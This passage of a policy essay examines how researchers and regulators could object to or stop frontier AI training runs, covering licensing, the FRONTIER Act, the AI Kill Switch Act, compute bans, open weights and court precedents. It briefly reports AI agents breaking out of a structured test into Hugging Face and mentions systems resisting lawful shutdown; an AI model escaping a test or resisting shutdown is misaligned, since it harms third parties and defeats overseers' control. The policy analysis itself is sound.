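A group that objects to many different projects would be harder to judge. The Center for Biological Diversity filed 15 petitions against oil, gas and related facilities in Colorado between 27 March and 19 May 2025, according to EPA. The petitions may be a campaign against an industry, or the state may have repeated the same mistake in many permits. The regulator can find out only by reading some of them. If an objection to one training run exposes a fault that others share, a general rule would save everyone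 from arguing about it again for each run.

Rival companies use the procedure too. In 1998 a company with its own power project in Hawaii petitioned against permits for two plants run by the state's electric utilities. This tactic would be much more attractive in AI if every objection automatically put training on hold, because a month's delay can matter commercially. Objections should therefore be screened before any hold begins.

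### Rivals who do not wait

Amodei rejects a full pause in AI development partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. A hold on one run would delay much less than a full pause, but it raises the same concern. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A 30-day hold would use up a twelfth to a sixth of such a lead, and holds on successive models could use up the rest.

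thezvi replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Export controls on chips are one of them. This is persuasive for an occasional hold of a few weeks but less so for a long one, since a lead of that size can disappear within a year.

The argument also holds only if the rival has to catch up through its own work. If a developer trains a model with weak security, a foreign government may steal the weights. Anthropic gave protecting its weights as a main reason for its delay, and a delay for this purpose could preserve more of the lead than it loses.

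Domestic competitors would gain more from a single hold, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The regulator could reduce this advantage by checking whether other developers' plans have the same fault. If the researcher's objection succeeded, for example, the regulator could require every developer planning similar tests to monitor those tests.

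## Regulators' powers to prohibit training or fine-tuning

A regulator can order developers to monitor their tests only if the law gives it power over how they train models. If developers need a licence before they train, researchers who object are arguing that the regulator should refuse the licence or attach conditions. If the regulator can order a run to stop, they are asking it to use that power. If the law bans certain training, they are reporting that someone is breaking the law or is about to.

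No US law seems to give officials a specific power to prohibit AI training or fine-tuning. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says that state laws and general-purpose statutes govern AI because Congress has not agreed on a federal framework. California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but not forbid a training run. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws.

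SB 53 could still have an indirect effect, because California can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework, including any promise in it to halt training, though the developer chooses what to promise. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its voluntary scaling policy separate, so a promise in the voluntary policy may have no legal force.

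Federal review is voluntary and comes much later than training. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full public release, according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026).

### Licences

If a training run needs a licence, the developer must wait for the regulator's approval, however long that takes. If the regulator only has the power to order a stop, the developer can carry on until it does so. An objector therefore has a much easier task under licensing, because the regulator must be satisfied with the plan before approving it, and the objector only has to show why the regulator should not be satisfied.

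*Certified Safe* proposes requiring two approvals, one before large-scale training and one before release. The regulator could easily consider the university researcher's objection during the first. If the application didn't provide for monitoring the hacking tests, the regulator could refuse it or make monitoring a condition of the licence.

During the run, the regulator can compare the model with the developer's predictions and may pause the run if the model is more capable than predicted. Suppose the developer predicted that the model would solve 30% of a set of hacking problems halfway through pre-training, and the safety measures were adequate for up to 40%. If the model solves 50%, an objector could point out that the regulator had approved safety measures for a weaker model, without having to prove that 50% is dangerous.

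Licensing takes a lot of work because the regulator has to study every plan, including the safe ones. The regulator could review ten large pre-training runs a year, but probably not every round of reinforcement learning.

A regulator could instead license the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models, as US law does in insurance and financial services. A company licence would cover reinforcement learning and research models without a new application each time. But an objection to one run would become a complaint about the whole company, and a regulator would hesitate to suspend the licence over one unmonitored test. The law would also need to let the regulator attach conditions to single runs.

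### Orders to stop a run

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would create the most detailed power to stop training. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement.

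Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Obernolte told Saxena that Congress could combine the bill with others for a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Their leaders support AI legislation but may face opposition from the White House, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

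The bill covers training, but its conditions for an order are hard to meet before a run starts. A catastrophic risk must meet SB 53's threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) and be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The risk must also be "imminent", which means present or impending. When the university researcher files the objection, on day −42, the hacking tests are still 216 days away. The researcher would struggle to show that any harm from them was impending, and showing $1 billion in damage would be even harder.

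The bill's definitions may also limit when the Secretary can suspend a run. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the example run passes that figure only on day 29. Read literally, this definition would prevent the Secretary from suspending the run before then. The bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover unfinished runs, but even this definition assumes that training has begun. An earlier bill that did not become law, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), defined a developer more broadly to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run".

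If the researcher did meet the test, the Secretary could tailor the order to the objection. An order could restrict part of a model's development and make the restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. It could therefore forbid unmonitored hacking tests without restricting the rest of the run.

The Secretary would usually have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding of imminent risk. Every order must state what would end it. If the developer asks for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, the Secretary has to decide within 30 days and has the burden of showing that the evidence supports the order.

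Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, more than the roughly $4.8 million a day the developer in the example would lose if its chips stood idle. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

#### The verifier's role

Independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would be the only outsiders with a formal route to the Secretary. Other outsiders could only write a letter. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to reply.

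A researcher might do better to write to the verifier. If new information invalidates a verifier's earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report this to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer then has seven days to describe in writing what it will do. The verifier does not have to read a researcher's letter, but it has good reason to, because it can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected and it never identified the problem.

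The weakness of this route is that the FRONTIER Act does not itself require the developer to fix a problem that is serious but not imminent, such as the unmonitored tests, although later regulations might. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day with a Republican co-sponsor. The act, also still a bill, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The listed actions include cutting off users and stopping a model from running, but not stopping its training.

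The Secretary could act only after an incident, such as a system resisting a lawful shutdown or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, so an objection to a planned run would come before the power applied. The bill also excludes what happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could answer that the test stopped being a test once the agents left it. The bill's text is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI publicly connected its models to the break-in.

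#### What the companies have proposed

Anthropic's position changed considerably in 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or deter a dangerous model's deployment, with fines tied to global revenue, but did not propose a power over training. Amodei's essay of the same name compared frontier models to aircraft and recommended blocking or reversing their release if they failed safety tests. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

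In November, four months after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's CEO proposed that the government also be able to block training. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model. Authorities could follow a defined procedure to stop training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable, or if the model had reached a certain level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

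This second ground would help an objector more than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary, notes that this ground is not limited to imminent risks, so an objector could simply argue that the developer lacks a required safeguard. Before pre-training, the regulator would still have to rely on a forecast of the new model's capability, so the power would work best against further training of an existing model.

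OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal legislation on 2 June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In July, Sam Altman told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment and that federal independent auditing made "a lot of sense" (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*). Testing before deployment can begin after training has finished, so his remarks do not amount to support for a power to stop a training run.

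The table compares the bills and proposals that would let a government order a stop.

| Proposal | Status | When the government could act | Can it stop training? | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Licensed verifiers must refer imminent risks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | After an incident | Not expressly | None |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Company proposal | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | No, only deployment | Independent evaluators |
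| Amodei, November 2026 | Company proposal | Unacceptable risk, or inadequate safeguards for the model's capability | Yes | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators |

None of these would give a researcher without a licence or a contract the right to a decision.

### Bans

A ban removes the regulator's discretion over individual training runs. An objector only has to show that the run falls within the ban, and how easy that is depends mostly on how the ban defines the prohibited training.

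Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar presented it as an alternative to Amodei's plan, according to Common Dreams. The bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has not become law. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), which criticizes the definitions as far too broad.

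Nobody can tell from a training plan whether the result will be superintelligent, so an objector could rarely prove in advance that a run would breach that part of the ban. Precursor traits are easier to report if a developer can aim for them or a tester can measure them. The pause would be the simplest to enforce against a planned run, if the law clearly defined the development it covered.

A limit on computing power is much clearer. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and countries would track AI chips to check compliance. The draft is a research proposal that no government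 has adopted.

The example run, at 6 × 10^26 FLOP, would be 600 times the MIRI limit. An objector could prove the breach from the number of chips and the planned running time. The university researcher's concern about monitoring would be irrelevant, because monitoring could not make the run legal.

The limit is clear because it depends only on computing power. By Belfield's estimate, GPT-4's training run used 20 times the limit, yet people have used GPT-4 for years without a catastrophe. MIRI wants such a low limit because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. The choice therefore depends on how close one thinks superintelligence is. Someone who expects it soon may accept losing many harmless models, while someone who thinks current risks are manageable would prefer a regulator that can judge each run individually.

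### Fine-tuning and public weights

While a developer keeps a model's weights private, a regulator can control fine-tuning by ordering that one company not to train the model further, or to switch off a service that lets customers fine-tune it. After the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can fine-tune a copy without asking.

The fine-tuning for hacking in the earlier example would take 1,000 chips about eight hours and cost about $17,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A regulator can look for a $100 million training run by tracking spending, but a $17,000 run would be hard to find this way because thousands of ordinary businesses spend that much on computing.

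An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover any version of the named model that someone makes by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another, as well as later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. It would not bind someone with no connection to them who had already downloaded the weights.

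The Secretary could perhaps send a separate order to an unrelated company that fine-tunes a public frontier model. The bill counts the computing power of the original run together with that of later modifications, so even a small company might count as a frontier developer. But the Secretary would have to know who the company was, and the US government could do little about a company abroad.

A ban on dangerous fine-tuning could therefore work against some people and not others:

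- The original developer could have to stop publishing new versions, but could not recall the old ones.
- Websites that host models could have to remove dangerous versions, though copies would survive elsewhere.
- Cloud companies could have to refuse customers who openly planned prohibited training, but they cannot easily tell what a customer's chips are doing.
- Businesses and universities would mostly obey, because they have names, addresses and money to lose.
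- An anonymous person with enough chips could ignore the ban until someone traced the model.

Such a ban would need to depend on the purpose of the training rather than its size, because even MIRI's limit for further training is about eight times the size of the run in the hacking example, although its draft would also require monitoring of some smaller runs. A law could forbid training a frontier model to help build biological weapons, or to remove its safeguards and distribute the result. Prosecutors could use the training data and the finished model as evidence. The law would need exceptions for researchers who remove safeguards to study them and for security firms that train models to find flaws, and some offenders would claim these exceptions.

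The last good opportunity to object is before the weights become public. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by listing the release of weights as an example of a change that could require a new risk assessment. An objector could ask the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model for hacking and report what it could do. The fine-tuning would cost about $17,000, almost nothing compared with the original run, and would test the model that criminals could soon have rather than the one the developer intended to release.

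### Connecting an objection to the power

A regulator with every power described above could still ignore an objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary must decide a developer's application to lift an emergency order within 14 days and explain any refusal in writing, but someone who asks the Secretary to issue an order has no right to a decision.

A short amendment could give designated organisations and accredited researchers the same treatment as developers. The following clause is illustrative:

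> Within 14 days after an objection passes screening, the Secretary shall decide whether to suspend or restrict the planned run and give the objector and the developer written reasons. If the Secretary does not decide in time, the objector may treat the objection as refused and ask for a review. Nothing in this section prevents the Secretary from acting without an objection.

The duty to decide matters because a form letter could easily satisfy a duty only to "consider" an objection. Under the earlier timetable, if the researcher's objection passed screening on day −37, the Secretary would have to decide by day −23, more than three weeks before the run.

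Requiring the Secretary to give written reasons would make them address the actual complaint. For example, replying that AI is important to the economy would not explain why nobody needs to monitor the hacking tests.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order. If five days pass without a decision, the request counts as refused, and the company can go to court. Under the same rule, the environmental groups that sued the EPA just to get an answer could have argued about the permits straight away.

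An appeal panel like the one in the earlier timetable could review refusals to stop a training run. It could send a bad decision back to the Secretary with a short deadline for reconsidering it, rather than order the run to stop. Otherwise, an objector could get the panel to use a power that Congress had given to the Secretary.

The last sentence of the clause is necessary because outsiders will miss things. The Secretary may learn of a danger from an employee or an intelligence agency, and should not have to find a researcher willing to object before acting. The sentence also stops a developer from arguing that a run must be safe because nobody objected.

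If Congress does not create such a right, the FRONTIER Act would probably prevent states from doing so, since the bill would bar them from adding duties to disclose information about a model's training that relates to catastrophic risk. The barred duties appear to include giving objectors the notice and documents they need. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this provision. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

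### Political misuse

A government with the power to stop training could use it to punish critics or reward friends among some of the most valuable companies in the world. In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries that blind trust in the state could leave frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He accepts that the security risks are real and wants solutions that distribute some of the power.

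The US government has already restricted AI companies without a law written for the purpose. In the summer of 2026, export controls from the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models out of use, as Roll Call reported. Export law controls who may receive a technology, so it was not designed to settle whether a model is safe. The episode shows that officials can act quickly when they want to, but it is little help to a researcher, because an improvised legal route has no published test for an objection to meet.

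The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more worrying. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Judges disagreed about whether the government's security concerns justified its actions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld the main one by two votes to one. An official who could also halt Anthropic's next training run would have had far more leverage over the contract.

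The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer avoid the bill's time limits and requirement for written findings by using export controls for that purpose. But officials who gave a different reason, such as a threat to military supply chains, could apparently still use other laws to restrict a model.

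The bill also leaves some room for abuse. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, so a developer might have to obey a baseless order for up to 45 days. In the example, leaving the chips idle for that long would cost $216 million. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, which limits the damage. Requiring the Secretary to publish provisional orders as well as final ones, with secrets removed, would make a political motive harder to hide.

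Discretion can also lead to inaction. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. An administration with that view might not use the emergency power even if the evidence was strong. thezvi has a similar worry about the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint and who would enforce much of the bill. State attorneys general could sue over some of the reporting duties, but only the Secretary could stop a run. A right to object would help with both dangers, because officials would have to explain why they acted or refused to act.

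### Capture by large companies

Critics of Amodei's plan argue that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) contends that large companies can afford compliance costs and influence standards more easily than new competitors can. Hot Air adds that the outside auditors the plan relies on are close to Anthropic, so a law requiring audits would give the company influence over its rivals.

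Hot Air also reproduces a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about 1% of what the largest models now use. On its own, this threshold would affect many smaller developers. But Anthropic's published framework applies only if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up below both amounts could train a model of any size without being covered. If the sample bill omits those conditions, the critics have a good point.

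The concern about auditors' independence is harder to address because so few people are qualified to do the work. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they were still independent. Amodei's plan would let government staff do the testing instead, which would reduce private auditors' influence but make political control easier.

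Designated objectors could help expose regulatory capture because they would not work for the developer or the regulator. If a regulator always rejected objections to one company's runs and upheld similar objections to its rivals' runs, the published reasons would show the pattern. But large companies could fund friendly objectors, so the accreditation rules matter more as the regulator's powers grow.

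### The loss of open models

People who publish and use open-weight models fear that strong regulatory powers would end these models. As thezvi points out, nobody can build a kill switch into weights that anyone can download. If the law required one, developers could not legally publish frontier weights. The public would lose, among other things, models that researchers can inspect and that businesses can run without depending on one supplier. According to Hot Air, Chinese open-weight models can cost as little as one-thirtieth as much as American companies' models, so many users might switch to them.

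Neither bill goes that far. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that provide access to a model as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which leaves out a developer that only publishes weights. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary only to raise its thresholds, so changing them could reduce the number of models covered but not increase it. This addresses some critics' worry that a hostile official could change the thresholds to bring small open models under the rules.

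An emergency order could still stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. thezvi argues that any serious law on such risks has to allow this, because a law that let people publish any model could not prevent a catastrophe that starts with a published one. This seems right for the most dangerous models, but it doesn't justify restricting the rest. Before blocking publication, a regulator could require evidence about the particular model, such as tests of fine-tuned copies. It could also consider whether equally capable weights were already public, since blocking publication would then burden users and protect almost nobody.

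## What courts can and cannot do

Without a statutory right to object, a researcher who wants a judge to stop a training run has to sue under a law written for some other purpose. If the suit succeeds, the judge can issue an injunction ordering the developer to stop, and can punish the developer for disobeying it. Outsiders stopped a risky US experiment this way in 1984. A later suit over a particle accelerator failed before any judge considered whether the machine was dangerous.

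### Standing and the test for an injunction

Anyone who sues in a US federal court must have standing. The Ninth Circuit's 2010 appeal ruling in the accelerator case, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*, sets out the usual test. Plaintiffs must show that they face a real injury, that the defendant's conduct causes it, and that a ruling in their favour would probably remedy it. The university researcher in the earlier example would probably fail, because worrying about unmonitored tests is not an injury. Hugging Face would have a better claim after July's break-in, though it would still have to show a credible threat of another one.

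A trial can take longer than a training run, so the plaintiff would ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is over. Under the test in the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether the plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how much the order would harm others, and what the public interest requires.

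This test works oddly when the alleged harm is a catastrophe. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the accelerator, points out that the destruction of the Earth outweighs almost any harm an injunction could cause, even if the judge discounts it heavily for being unlikely. The plaintiff still needs some prospect of winning the case, but the hearing may come only ten days after the suit begins, which leaves the judge very little time to learn the physics.

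### How outsiders stopped the Berkeley bacteria

In 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to let them spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Natural bacteria of this kind trigger frost on crops, and the scientists hoped the altered ones would displace them. They needed permission because the university received NIH money for genetic research. The spraying would have been the first NIH-approved release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment.

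NIH's advisory committee first voted seven to five in favour, with two abstentions, but the director postponed a decision. The scientists then cut the number of sites from six to one. The committee approved the new plan by 19 votes to none, and the director agreed in June 1983. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued that September. On 18 May 1984, a week before the experiment was due to start, a judge stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other release.

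The D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the Berkeley experiment in February 1985. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, and NIH had itself identified the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard in a 1976 study. Yet in its only recorded discussion of spread, a single sentence taken almost word for word from the scientists' application, NIH said that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The court did not have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous, because NIH's committee had clearly skipped a required step by not considering what those few might do.

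The university raised defences that an AI developer might also try. It argued that the Act binds only federal agencies, but the court held that a judge could stop the university too, because it could not lawfully start without a valid federal approval. The university also argued that nobody had objected when NIH invited comments. The court excused this because the first release of its kind was so important to the public. The court also treated the missing assessment as an irreparable injury in itself, so the groups did not have to prove ecological damage.

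Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but criticised the groups for not going to NIH first. He thought NIH would probably have answered their objections, and he warned that opponents of science could use environmental lawsuits to cause "unconscionable delays". A formal period for objections would meet much of his criticism.

The victory was narrow. The D.C. Circuit lifted the wider ban on other releases. In June 1985 a judge refused to stop NIH from reviewing private companies' experiments, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported. The same foundation sued again when the Environmental Protection Agency permitted a company to test similar bacteria, but it lost, according to ELR's case summary *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Researchers sprayed the bacteria on California fields in 1987, three years later than planned.

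### Why the collider suit failed

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They alleged that it might create a black hole or set off one of two other runaway reactions that would destroy the Earth. They sued CERN (the European laboratory that runs the collider) and two US agencies that had helped pay for it. Like the groups in the Berkeley case, they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act.

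In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider because the collider was not a "major Federal action" under the National Environmental Policy Act. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor accepted that the debate over the collider's safety concerned not only physicists, but held that Congress had not passed the Act to let people conduct that debate in federal court.

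The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on a different ground, that Wagner had no standing. The court said a "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. Even if it had been, the US government did not control the collider and so had not caused the danger. A ruling could not have helped either, because Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The government had also argued, as Tan explains in a law-review blog post, that harm to the whole world was not personal to Sancho, but the court did not rely on that argument.

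Neither court decided whether the collider was safe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) argues that judges should take up such questions and cannot simply defer to experts. About half of the world's particle physicists used CERN for their research, and all five members of its safety group came from its own theory division. Physicists' reassurances also kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two years later others calculated that this one might. CERN then argued that any black hole would evaporate, but stopped relying on that argument after a leading scientist questioned the theory.

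Johnson adds that a tiny calculated probability means little if the calculation could be wrong. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is mistaken. If the chance of disaster in that case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Johnson wants judges to reason qualitatively instead. A judge who cannot check the physics can still ask who wrote the safety report and why its argument has changed.

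The plaintiffs in the Berkeley case won because NIH had to approve the experiment and had left a known hazard out of its review. The judges could order NIH to review that hazard without settling the science themselves. Sancho and Wagner alleged a far greater harm but failed, because they had no US approval to challenge and were asking American judges to control a European machine.

Like the Berkeley complaint, the university researcher's complaint about unmonitored tests points to something missing from a document. But without a US licensing law, there is no approval to challenge. Even with such a law, the regulator would usually win if it had addressed the point in writing. In a later case about NIH's rules on genetic research, the court would overturn a decision only if it was unreasonable given the scientific evidence, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989).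 A challenge to a government laboratory for dangerous germs failed because the agency had taken a "hard look" at terrorism and theft, according to ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012).

### The November 2026 suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

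The nonprofits have no federal approval to challenge, so they rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair business practices. They say the companies are violating state policies on developing frontier AI safely, avoiding public nuisances (harms to the health or comfort of the community) and protecting computers from intruders. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Two days before the suit, for example, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

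The court does not appear to have ruled on anything by early December. The nonprofits will probably first have to show that they have standing. The federal test does not apply in a state court, but California lets private plaintiffs use this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that was suing the health insurer Aetna, as long as the association had not spent those resources on the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits therefore have a reasonable chance of establishing standing.

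The order's breadth is a bigger problem. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere are actual harm, which Sancho and Wagner could not show, but they support an order to contain and monitor agents better than a freeze on all progress. In the Berkeley case, the appeal judges kept the order against one badly reviewed experiment and lifted the general one. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at some tasks and worse at others.

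The companies may argue that the decision belongs to elected politicians. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has already used this defence against a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court in 2025 to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show it had proper safety measures. California judges can also decline to use the unfair practices law to settle complex economic policy.

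The companies could also try to move the case to federal court, which can delay it by months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, OpenAI did this in July to a suit that Florida had filed in June. Seven weeks after the state asked to move the case back, the judge had not decided. The same article reports that New Mexico kept its case against Meta in state court, where its public nuisance claim led to an order for $567 million to remedy the nuisance.

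State governments have an advantage over nonprofits because consumer protection laws authorise them to sue even if they have not lost money themselves. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request is still pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida's request is more practical because a judge can check whether an outside reviewer is in place much more easily than whether a model is aligned with human values.

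People can also use the courts to oppose a slowdown. In September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for allegedly agreeing to slow development together, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A regulator's hold on one developer would involve no agreement between rivals, so it should avoid this problem.

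### Free speech and a ban on training

If Congress restricted training, developers could challenge the law itself. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how approval rules, such as licences for training or release, and research classification would fare in court. Under research classification, the government would make dangerous AI research secret, as it does with nuclear weapon design. Scher works at MIRI, which wants to ban superintelligence, so the paper is unlikely to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

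The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which stops speech before it happens. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not a model's weights, which only instruct a machine. They say it does not cover hardware at all.

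Mark and Scher rate both policies as sound but expect free-speech law to be a much greater obstacle to classifying research. A secrecy order stops people from publishing ideas, so the government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It could not prove this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. In that case, the government had direct evidence of what such a bomb could do. Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration for AI in 2025, and the break-ins of 2026 fall far short of one.

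Courts accept a licensing scheme that restricts speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and if the government has to justify any refusal. The last condition would conflict with proposals to make the developer prove that a run is safe, but only if a court treated training as speech. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the regulator to defend a refusal in court.

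A complete ban is legally riskier than a licence. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI at all, prohibiting development outright would come close to a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. An injunction against speech is also a prior restraint, so the five companies in San Francisco could make the same argument. A limit on computing power would probably be easier to defend than a ban on a type of research, since it would apply regardless of a model's output.

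### Slow rulemaking

Approval rules would face more trouble from the law on government agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for rules of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to approve or refuse frontier models. If an objector persuaded an agency to stop a run anyway, a court could cancel the order.

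Once Congress had granted the power, the agency would still have to write detailed rules. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review an important draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps alone can take 240 days, longer than the 174 days of pre-training in the earlier example. The forms that developers fill in need separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

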